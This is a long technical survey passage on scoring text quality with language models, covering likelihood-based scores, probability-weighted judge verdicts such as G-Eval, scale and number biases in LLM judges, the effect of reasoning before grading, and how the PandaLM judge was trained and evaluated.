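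For dialogue, the score is the probability of the answer "Yes", so this failure does not concern the probability of the conversation. Perhaps the tuning concentrated so much probability on one answer that "Yes" was nearly as probable for mediocre conversations as for good ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003 did much better than its predecessor on the fluency of single replies, 36.7 against 16.0, with the same kind of prompt.

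These answer probabilities also depended on the wording of the question. With text-curie-001, asking whether a reply was interesting gave a correlation of 30.8 with the ratings for interest (36.9 in the appendix). Asking whether it was interesting, specific and engaging gave 48.6, a far larger change than instructions usually made on SummEval.

Where the two davinci models scored the text itself, the later one held up well. On SummEval, with an instruction, the correlations were:

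| Model | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.4 | 38.1 | 44.9 | 40.3 |

When scoring the fluency of translations without worked examples, text-davinci-003 reached 21.3 and text-davinci-001 reached 8.6. So the collapse on conversations doesn't mean that tuning on human feedback ruins likelihood scores in general.

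### Likelihood scores from larger models

Larger models predict text better, so length, wording and blandness might matter less in their scores. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested how the ranking of true and false statements changes with model size. They used 95 open-weight models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, and 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets.

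Another model, gpt-oss-20b, first turned every answer option into a statement, for example "The type of water formation formed by clouds is [answer]." Each of the 95 models then computed the perplexity of each statement separately, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counted as its choice. In a separate test, each model chose an answer from a prompt containing the question and all its options.

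The accuracy of statement ranking rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results, and instruction tuning made little difference to it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, while large models did far better. Prompting overtook ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models. For most models, the two top-ranked statements had almost the same perplexity.

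Some of that closeness comes from averaging over every token. The statements for one question share most of their words, so the few tokens that differ have little influence on the average. If the options differ in length, the shared words can change the ranking.

In a control experiment, Bondielli and colleagues gave 51 models the question and the full list of options, then computed the perplexity of each option as the continuation. Accuracy now rose with model size much as it did for prompted answers. The two accuracy measures had a correlation of 0.54 across models, and their slopes did not differ significantly, though 51 models are too few to establish that the slopes are equal. The researchers infer that listing the options lets a model use what it has learned about choosing answers. But the control also dropped the shared words from the average, so it does not isolate the effect of the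 list.

The study's main lesson for judging free text is that a model's skill at answering questions is a poor guide to how well its probabilities rank texts. Its statements were also easy to compare. A judge model found that the options for a question shared a sentence template 95% of the time, whereas two summaries of an article can differ in length, order and vocabulary. Even so, Bondielli and colleagues say that competition between paraphrases and differences in style may have affected their results.

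The slow improvement with size carries over less clearly to evaluating summaries. A statement about clouds came with no source text, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. An evaluator of summaries is given the article, and checking a summary against it is a different task. In the GPTScore experiment, the larger OPT model was much better on consistency, though not on coherence. Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure fluency or coherence, since a false statement can be well written.

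### Subtracting the text's own probability

If a reply is likely in any conversation, its high score in this one means little. A simple correction subtracts the log-probability that the text has without the source:

corrected score = log p(h | x) − log p(h)

The result is the pointwise mutual information of h and x, which measures how much the source raises the probability of the text. With invented numbers for two replies in a conversation about a film:

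| Reply | With conversation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| That sounds great | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| The sequel drops her brother's story | −22 | −34 | 12 |

After the correction, the bland reply no longer scores highest. The correction also reduces the penalty for rare words, because they are improbable with or without the source.

The correction can also remove the effect of competing wordings. Suppose the model first chooses a content C and then a wording h, with a probability that depends only on C. Then p(h | x) = p(C | x) × p(h | C) and p(h) = p(C) × p(h | C). Dividing the first by the second cancels p(h | C) and leaves p(C | x) / p(C), which is the same for every wording of C. Real sources also influence word choice, so the cancellation is only approximate.

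The subtraction creates new problems. Bad grammar is improbable with or without the source, so the subtraction removes much of the penalty for it and makes the corrected score a poor measure of fluency. Words copied from the source gain the most, even in a false sentence. The sentence about the manhole cover would probably score well, as it would with ROUGE. Computing p(h) also requires a starting point. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* mentions an empty text, a marker for the beginning of a text or a placeholder such as "Answer:", and each can give a different number. Bondielli and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind for their statements but leave it to future work.

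### Weighting tokens

Giving rare words more weight did not help BARTScore, as Yuan and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues put the weights on errors instead. With B for the BARTScore of a text given the reference r, y for the original translation and y* for the repaired one, their score is

BARTScore++ = −[ω₁ (B(y*) − B(y)) + ω₂ (B(r) − B(y*))]

The first bracket measures how much the repairs raised the score, which is −1.24 − (−3.81) = 2.57 for the bookstore translation. The second measures how far the repaired text's score still is from the reference's. If both weights are 1, y* cancels and the formula reduces to B(y) − B(r). For translations of the same sentence, this gives the same ranking as plain BARTScore, so any improvement in that ranking must come from unequal weights.

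The gains were mostly small. For translation from five less widely used languages, the average Kendall correlation rose from 0.198 to 0.202. Across nine tests on summaries, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.513 to 0.517. The largest gain on these tests was for informativeness on Newsroom, from 0.647 to 0.686. To get these gains, the program has to score many candidate repairs. It looks for errors by finding the least probable token, so it can mistake a correct but unusual word for an error, and the weights can't correct this.

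### Contrasting two models

A small model and a large one both learn that stock phrases are common and surnames rare. Subtracting one score from the other could remove this shared part and leave what only the large model has learned:

contrast = log p_large(h | x) − log p_small(h | x)

Subtracting a small model's score from a large model's requires both scores to cover the same text, and is easiest when the models split text into tokens in the same way. The subtraction might bring out a useful signal on consistency, where the larger OPT model had an advantage over the smaller one. It could remove most of the useful signal on coherence, because the larger model had no advantage there. A large difference between the scores can also mean only that the small model gave the text a very low probability.

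### Comparing a tuned model with its starting point

Preference tuning trains a model on human choices between answers. Comparing the tuned model with the version from which it started should show what the tuning taught it to favour. In a common form of this training, the model maximises a reward r(x, h) while paying a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible tuned model then satisfies

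p_tuned(h | x) = p_start(h | x) × exp(r(x, h) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, h) = β log [p_tuned(h | x) / p_start(h | x)] + β log Z(x)

The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore contains the reward that the training optimised. A reply does not score higher just because it was already likely before the tuning.

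Z(x) is unknown and differs between prompts. It cancels when an evaluator compares two replies to the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ, so the log-ratio is suited to choosing between summaries of one article but not to ranking summaries of different articles. The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum. The reward reflects whatever the people or models supplying the preferences liked, which may include length or a friendly tone.

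The ratio also depends on which model is used as the starting point. Many model families, including most of those that Bondielli and colleagues tested, come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on preferences, so the ratio between the probabilities that the two versions give a text also measures how closely the text resembles those examples, including the layout of a chat reply.

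## Asking a model for a verdict and reading the probability of its answer

A likelihood score drops whenever a text contains an improbable word, even if it is the right word. A prompted judge avoids this because the finished summary is part of its input, and the evaluator uses only the probability of the answer that the summary is good. Fu and colleagues had already scored FED's conversations this way.

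### Written grades, "yes" and weighted averages

Suppose a judge has to rate the coherence of two summaries from 1 to 5. At the point where the grade should come, the model has a probability for every possible next token:

| Summary | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written grade | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

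The model normally writes the most probable grade, so both summaries get a 4. The weighted average uses the probability of every grade and separates them. It is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1 for A and 3.7 for B.

The judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the summary coherent?" The score is then

s = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score as a baseline for checking the reasoning of language models. The written answer reduces the score to "yes" or "no", which loses most of the information needed for ranking, since texts with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both get a "yes".

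A judge can also write a probability itself. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of AI agents, includes both kinds of judge. With one prompt, the model writes a number between 0 and 1, which becomes the score. With the other, it may answer only "Yes" or "No", and a program computes s from the token probabilities. The written number is a grade on a fine scale, and it need not match the probability that the model gives to "Yes".

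An answer's probability can be split across several tokens, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This can give a different verdict from a model that always writes its most probable token. If one answer has two variants with a probability of 0.25 each and another has a single variant with 0.40, the first answer wins by 0.50 to 0.40 when the variants are added up, but the model would write the second.

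The total before rescaling also shows how closely the model keeps to the requested format. If "yes" and "no" together have a probability of only 0.1, s is based on just a tenth of the model's probability. Scales with two-digit grades also need a correction, because a "1" may be the beginning of "12". The depression study's intended rule multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that no further digit follows.

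### G-Eval step by step

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) builds an evaluator around the weighted average. Its prompt first describes the task, rating one summary of a news article on one aspect, and then defines that aspect. Coherence, for example, is "the collective quality of all sentences", and a coherent summary should build from sentence to sentence rather than be a heap of related information.

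The prompt then continues with the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model writes the steps itself. For coherence, the steps were to identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call these steps a chain of thought. That term usually means reasoning about the case at hand, but here the model writes the steps before it receives any summary, and they become a fixed part of the prompt.

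The program adds the article, the summary and a form that ends with "Coherence:". The form allows only a score, so the next token should be the grade. With s₁ to sₙ for the possible grades, the final score is

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

In the paper's example, an article reports that Paul Merson had restarted a row with the footballer Andros Townsend, who had come on with seven minutes left. The summary says instead that Merson came on, and its weighted coherence score is 2.59.

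Liu and colleagues weighted the grades for two reasons. On some tasks, the models gave most texts the same grade, such as 3 out of 5. They also usually wrote whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many texts tied.

G-Eval used text-davinci-003, which returned token probabilities, and GPT-4, which at the time did not. For GPT-4, G-Eval sampled 20 answers per summary and used the frequency of each grade as its probability. Sampling adds noise. For summary A above, the average of 20 sampled grades has a standard error of about 0.16. If two such summaries had true averages 0.1 apart, the samples would put them in the wrong order roughly a third of the time.

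The per-article Spearman correlations on SummEval were:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore with text-davinci-003 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with text-davinci-003 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

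G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest correlation on every aspect, ahead of UniEval, a smaller model trained to answer questions about the quality of a text. But with text-davinci-003, the only model in the table that both methods used, G-Eval was slightly worse on average than GPTScore. It was a little better on three aspects and clearly worse on consistency. The comparison is not exact, because the GPTScore figures are the same as those Fu and colleagues obtained on a sample of SummEval. Still, most of G-Eval's lead over GPTScore seems to come from GPT-4, whose token probabilities nobody outside OpenAI could use for a likelihood score.

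Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Their averages for G-Eval do not match the four correlations printed beside them, and the difference affects the conclusion:

| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Average in the paper | Mean of the four aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Most direct grade, without weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Without generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
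| Plain request for a grade from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The weighting and the generated steps each added between 0.01 and 0.02, using either the paper's averages or the recalculated ones. The plain request, which left out the task description, the definition of the aspect and the steps, lowered the paper's average by 0.035 and the recalculated one by 0.071. The weighting mattered more for text-davinci-003, where removing it lowered the average from 0.401 to 0.346.

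By contrast, Kendall's τ for GPT-4 rose from 0.418 to 0.446 without the weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to tied scores, which count neither for nor against the judge. A judge that gives difficult pairs equal scores avoids ranking them wrongly, so the higher τ does not mean it ranks summaries better.

G-Eval matched human judgements of factual consistency better than tuned BARTScore did on XSUM summaries. BARTScore's Pearson correlation with those judgements was 0.18, while G-Eval's was 0.56 with GPT-4 but only 0.21 with text-davinci-003. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, BARTScore had a higher Pearson correlation than G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.74 against 0.63, though their Spearman correlations were almost equal. The choice of model made little difference on Topical-Chat, a set of rated dialogue replies, where G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.585 with text-davinci-003 and 0.588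 with GPT-4.

### The probability of "yes" against a written grade

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, compared "yes" probabilities with written grades. ChatGPT wrote a grade from 0 to 100. It did not return token probabilities, so Chen and colleagues took the probability of "yes" from text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003. To save money, they used only 20 of SummEval's 100 articles. The Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, were:

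| Evaluator | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | 43.3 | 28.7 | 42.7 | 36.1 |
| "Yes" from text-davinci-001 | −1.7 | −5.6 | 19.7 | 8.4 |
| "Yes" from text-davinci-003 | 57.4 | 32.9 | 35.2 | 28.1 |
| Written grade from ChatGPT | 52.2 | 19.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |

For coherence, the "yes" probability from text-davinci-003 matched the human ratings better than ChatGPT's grade did, while text-davinci-001's was useless. Chen and colleagues suggest that tuning on human feedback may have helped text-davinci-003 answer as instructed. The tuning probably improved its verdicts, but text-davinci-003 was also built on GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-3, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

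The formula may have made the gap larger. The API returned only the five most probable tokens, so Chen and colleagues used the larger of p(yes) and 1 − p(no). p(yes) and p(no) cannot add up to more than 1, so the larger value is 1 − p(no). Any probability on an unrelated token, such as "The", therefore counted as approval. This would hurt a model that often ignored the request for a yes or no, as the older model may have done. The paper does not report how often that happened.

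Chen and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003 on the FED conversations, on which it had done badly in the GPTScore experiment. In their test, it beat text-davinci-001 on nine of the ten ratings, and its correlation with the overall rating was 58.0, against 39.4 for the older model. The exception was diversity, on which the older model did better in both studies. Both studies used the probability of an affirmative answer, but their questions, formulas and samples differed. The poor results that Fu and colleagues found must therefore come at least partly from their set-up, not from tuning on feedback alone.

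ChatGPT's written grades did better on stories. On 200 story openings with five machine-written continuations each, they had a correlation of 49.9 with human ratings, compared with 37.9 for the probability text-davinci-003 gave to "yes". Chen and colleagues point out that these probabilities were bunched in a narrow range. Yet on pairs with close human ratings, the probabilities did better, with a Kendall correlation of 27.9 against 16.8 for the grades, perhaps because they have many decimal places while the grades were whole numbers. On easy pairs, the grades led by 82.5 to 66.7.

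### Perplexity against more and less detailed prompts

In the GPTScore and G-Eval comparisons, the model and the prompt often changed along with the scoring method. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of instruction more systematically, using eight test sets with 34 criteria in total. The test sets included SummEval, collections of stories and step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems.

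In the condition without a grading prompt, the score was the text's perplexity given only the task. The generic prompt requested a grade from 1 to 5 for quality. The next prompt named the criterion, for example "logicality", and the most detailed one also defined it and described what each grade meant. For the three prompts, they averaged 20 sampled grades. The Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over all criteria, were:

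| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Perplexity did better than all the prompts for Mistral but worse than all of them for the larger Llama model, where the generic prompt beat it only slightly.

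Perplexity did best on what Murugadoss and colleagues call content criteria, which concern how well a text presents its material. Its average correlation on these was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting. It reached 0.43 for fluency, where all three prompts stayed near 0.31, and 0.73 for readability, where the prompts reached at most 0.34. It did much worse on naturalness, with 0.27 compared with about 0.46 for the prompts. It was nearly useless for groundedness, which measures whether a conversational reply uses the facts supplied. The open-weight models' correlations there ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.36 with a generic prompt.

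Perplexity's lead on content criteria depends partly on harmlessness, where its correlation with human ratings was exactly 1.000, which is implausible unless very few texts went into it. Across the seven content criteria with separate figures in the paper, perplexity averages 0.55. Without harmlessness, the average falls to 0.47, still higher than the 0.42 for the generic prompt. The comparison also mixes different sets of models, because the GPT models had no perplexity scores. Still, it shows that perplexity can compete with a basic prompt when the criterion is close to good prose.

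Detailed rubrics helped little. Murugadoss and colleagues found a gain of at most 4% when they combined all the criteria. Some results differed widely from this average. Llama 3 8B rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 fell from 0.367 to 0.334. The gains were larger for unusual criteria, such as how surprising a story is. For GPT-4 Turbo, describing each grade added almost nothing once the prompt had named the criterion. Chen and colleagues similarly found that describing five bands of quality lowered ChatGPT's correlation on stories from 49.9 to 46.1.

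The choice of model could matter far more than the rubric. GPT-4's grades for logical correctness reached a correlation of 0.68, and Llama 3 70B's only 0.34. All the judges except GPT-4 mostly gave high grades even to wrong answers. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be able to solve a problem itself to recognise a wrong solution.

### Why the average of the grades beats the written grade

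The largest test of weighted averages is *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2, which was fine-tuned for judging. The test data were 2,985 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. One answer in each pair was known to be better, and all the human judges had agreed on the MT-Bench pairs.

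In the simplest setting, the judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher-scoring answer counted as its choice. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Wang and colleagues also tested judges that graded both answers in one prompt or named the better one. The average verdict was more accurate than the most probable one in 92 of 120 comparisons, which included judging with and without written reasoning and counted RewardBench's four parts separately.

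For separate grading on RewardBench, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Judge | Written grade, after reasoning | Written grade, no reasoning | Average, after reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Ties account for nearly all of the average's gain in accuracy over the written grade. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both answers the same grade in 17% of pairs. The average chose correctly in 72% of those pairs, while a tie counts as 50%, so breaking the ties should add 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0. Llama tied on 35% of pairs, and the average was right on 69% of them, giving an expected gain of 6.7 points and an actual gain of 7.1.

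When Wang and colleagues tried a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's written grades tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Rounding the average to a whole number on the same scale produced ties on only 3% of pairs and an accuracy of 86.5%. So a user who needs whole-number grades can still get most of the benefit of averaging by rounding afterwards.

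One method of penalising uncertainty lowered each answer's average grade according to how far the distribution spread below it, so an answer with some chance of a very bad grade lost points. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%, much smaller gains than those from averaging.

Probabilities also help when a judge chooses between two answers. Judges may favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators commonly judge each pair twice, swapping the order. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The two written verdicts contradict each other and produce a tie, but the average probability is 0.65, so A wins. With Llama as the judge on RewardBench and ties allowed, combining the probabilities before choosing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

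### Why reasoning before the grade can hurt

Wang and colleagues also found that judges often did worse if they wrote an explanation first. Leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases where the judge gave grades and the evaluator averaged them. In the RewardBench results above, leaving it out improved results across the four judges by 6.5 points when the evaluator used the average, but by only 1.4 points when it used the written grade.

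The reason seems to be that an explanation commits the model to one view of the text. Writing r for a possible explanation, the probability of a grade is

p(grade | text) = Σᵣ p(r | text) × p(grade | r, text)

If half of the explanations a model might write praise a summary's clear opening and lead to a 5, and the other half criticise its abrupt ending and lead to a 3, the average grade is 4. But the model writes only one explanation before grading, and almost all the probability then falls on the grade that explanation leads to. The token probabilities therefore no longer reflect the model's uncertainty between a 5 and a 3.

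The measured distributions fit this account. Wang and colleagues rescaled the grades to between 0 and 1 and computed the average standard deviation of each distribution. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, it was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, and for Llama it was 0.101 and 0.060. Chen and colleagues had earlier also found a small loss, with ChatGPT's correlation on stories falling from 49.9 to 47.2 when it gave reasons first, even though they averaged the grades from five sampled answers. They noticed that its reasons were mostly negative and similar across stories, and the grades also became more similar.

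G-Eval's generated steps avoid this problem because they come before the article and the summary and are the same for every text. The steps can improve the instructions without committing the model to a judgement of a particular summary.

Explanations still helped when the small models had to name the better of two answers directly. Without one, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is hard for a small model, so reasoning first helps more than the resulting loss of spread in its probabilities hurts. When Prometheus 2 instead graded both answers in one prompt, it reached 80.9% without an explanation. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and did not test models trained to reason at length.

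### Scales and favoured numbers

A model may give a grade extra probability just because it often writes that number, whereas averaging assumes that the probability depends on the text. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after instruction and preference tuning. After tuning, the models favoured certain grades more strongly and their evaluations were worse. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' tuned model was better at answering "yes" or "no". Tuning may therefore improve a model's understanding of the question and still distort how it uses a number scale. In the same 2026 study, changing the range of grades reduced the distortion and in some cases raised the correlation with human judgement.

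In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the range of the scale matters. They had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and converted all the grades to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with the grades on the 0-to-5 scale, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The choice of scale affected grades more on tasks that call for judgement, such as assessing a piece of writing, than on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

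Grades differed even between common scales. For answers to prompts with explicit instructions, such as a word limit, 24.2% of grades changed by more than 10 points out of 100 between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales. Rounding does not explain these cases, because rounding a mark out of 100 to the nearest of six grades shifts it by at most 10 points.

Score ranges with unusual endpoints can distort the results. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That may have stood for top marks, but it converts to only 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, the judge gave the full 5 in 78.9% of cases. A range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused less distortion because the judge often wrote 2.0, which is near the maximum.

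Stronger judges were generally, but not always, steadier. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5.4's grades moved by more than 10 points in 12.7% of cases, compared with 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 94.0% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, this reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's grades that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for difficult chatbot prompts.

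These figures measure how far the grades move, but not how well the grades match human ratings. If every grade moved by the same amount, the ranking of the texts would stay the same.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure a model's favoured numbers and remove their effect. They asked each model for random numbers within the grading range and recorded the probability of every number. If the model had no favourites, all numbers would be equally likely. For each grade y, the correction is

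B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

where U(y) is the equal share and P_random(y) is the probability that the model actually gave. The program adds λ × B(y) to the model's raw score for the grade before turning the scores into probabilities. The strength λ comes from a set of texts with human ratings.

Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 gives 5 a probability of 0.4 and each other number 0.15. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the probability of grade 5 by 0.2/0.4 and the probabilities of the other grades by 0.2/0.15, then rescales them all so that they sum to 1. Summary A's probabilities for 3, 4 and 5 change from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.25, 0.62 and 0.14, and its average falls from 4.1 to 3.9.

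Asato and colleagues used G-Eval's weighted average with five open-weight models. On SummEval's coherence ratings, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation from 34.4 to 35.0, and to 38.0 when the request for a random number also included the grading instructions. The effect varied by model. Gemma rose from 31.6 to 38.8, while Mistral fell from 45.6 to 45.4.

On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, the correction helped little. Most of the models graded nearly everything 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 but rarely produced a 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely.

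### Verdict probabilities from reasoning models

The probabilities become even less spread out when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated emotions in videos on a scale from 1 to 5. All three reasoning models tested put nearly all the probability on a single grade when reasoning was switched on, and spread it more widely when reasoning was off or reduced to a minimum. After reasoning, the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities is therefore almost the same as the grade the model writes.

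The probabilities are still available from open-weight models. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, reads them at the final answer, after the model has generated its reasoning. For some models, it had probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens. This matters less for a verdict than for a likelihood score, because a scale from 1 to 5 has few possible answers and the ones that matter are the most probable.

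With closed models, a user often has to choose between reasoning and probabilities, since OpenAI's API has not returned both together and Claude models return no probabilities. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview returned probabilities with reasoning on, but nearly all the probability was on one grade. Some researchers keep an older judge so that their results can be compared with earlier work. For example, Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, followed the procedure of previous studies and used GPT-4o to grade answers from 0 to 100 by a probability-weighted average.

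Sampling several answers and averaging their grades, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, works with any model. It also suits prompts that ask for an explanation, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning and the average restores some of the spread that a single answer loses. However, the model must generate the full reasoning again for every sample. Small samples can also miss rare grades. Twenty samples miss a grade with a probability of 5% more than a third of the time, whereas a single reading of the token probabilities would include it.

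## How PandaLM was trained and tested

Developers teach a small language model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on example instructions and answers, a step called instruction tuning. The result depends on settings such as the learning rate (how far each update changes the model) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). In 2023, many developers copied these settings from Alpaca, a project that had tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions, although other models might have needed different ones. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built PandaLM, a fine-tuned judge model, to find better settings for each model.

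Finding good settings means tuning a model many times and comparing the results. According to the project's README, copied on ecosyste.ms (2024), a tuning run can take a few hours on a consumer graphics card, so paying people or a hosted model to judge the results can cost more than the training. PandaLM was intended for research groups with little money and organisations that could not send confidential data to another company. A hosted model may also change without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. PandaLM's weights are public, so users can keep running the same judge on their own machines.

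### From GPT-3.5's verdicts to a judge

The training instructions came from Alpaca. Five models with about 7 billion parameters each answered them: LLaMA-7B, Bloom-7B, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B, OPT-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Wang and colleagues had tuned all five on Alpaca's data with Alpaca's settings. GPT-3.5, the teacher model, compared two answers at a time and wrote a verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie"), a short reason and a reference answer. Wang and colleagues prompted it to consider correctness, conciseness, clarity, completeness and formality, and to look for faults such as bad logic and repetition.

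One of the resulting examples is:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find an example of the given kind of data |
| Input | Qualitative data |
| Response 1 | An example of qualitative data is customer feedback. |
| Response 2 | An example of qualitative data is a customer review. |
| Verdict | Tie |
| Reason | Both responses are correct and provide similar examples of qualitative data. |
| Reference answer | An example of qualitative data is an interview transcript. |

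PandaLM receives the first four parts and learns to write the last three.

GPT-3.5's verdict sometimes changed when the two answers were swapped. Wang and colleagues dropped those examples, along with evaluations that were invalid in other ways, which cut the data from 1 million examples to 300,000. They do not report how many examples each rule removed. The swap test removes verdicts that depended on position, but not mistakes that GPT-3.5 makes in both orders, such as always preferring the longer answer. It probably also removes close pairs more often than clear ones, since even a slight preference for one position can reverse a close verdict. If so, PandaLM had fewer close pairs to train on, and such pairs are common when two versions of the same model differ only in their training settings.

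The 7-billion-parameter judge, PandaLM-7B, started from LLaMA. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of GPT-3.5's evaluation, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the negative log-likelihood, so training makes the teacher's text more probable. PandaLM writes its verdict as the first part of its evaluation rather than through a separate output. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it cannot improve the verdict. In the example above, the verdict is one word out of 21, so most of the loss comes from the reason and the reference answer.

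Training ran for two epochs on eight A100 graphics cards, with about 4,700 updates of 128 examples each. The program cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues also trained a larger judge, PandaLM-70B, from Llama 2 70B.

### A test set of clear cases

To test PandaLM, Wang and colleagues used instructions that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct, to imitate requests from users of apps and websites. One instruction was to categorise a news headline about a Banksy exhibition. OPT-7B's answer was "Politics" and Pythia-6.9B's was "Arts & Culture". All three annotators preferred the second.

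The answers in the test set came from the same five tuned models as those in the training data. The instructions and human labels were new, but PandaLM had been trained on many thousands of answers by these models, so the test set is largely in-domain.

Three trained annotators from an outside company labelled 2,500 pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues then removed pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, explaining that these needed extra knowledge or information that was hard to find. In the remaining 999 pairs, the annotators preferred response 1 in 422, response 2 in 472 and called 105 a tie. Cohen's kappa was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88 for the three pairings of annotators.

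These kappas are high partly because the filtering removed three-fifths of the pairs for annotator disagreement, so they do not show how well people agree on such answers in general. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but a judge would probably do worse on the full 2,500 pairs.

### Is the 7B model comparable to GPT-4?

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The results were:

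| Judge | Accuracy | Correct pairs out of 999 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 629 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 664 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 592 |
| PandaLM-70B, tuned with LoRA | 61.9% | 618 |
| PandaLM-70B | 66.9% | 668 |

LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

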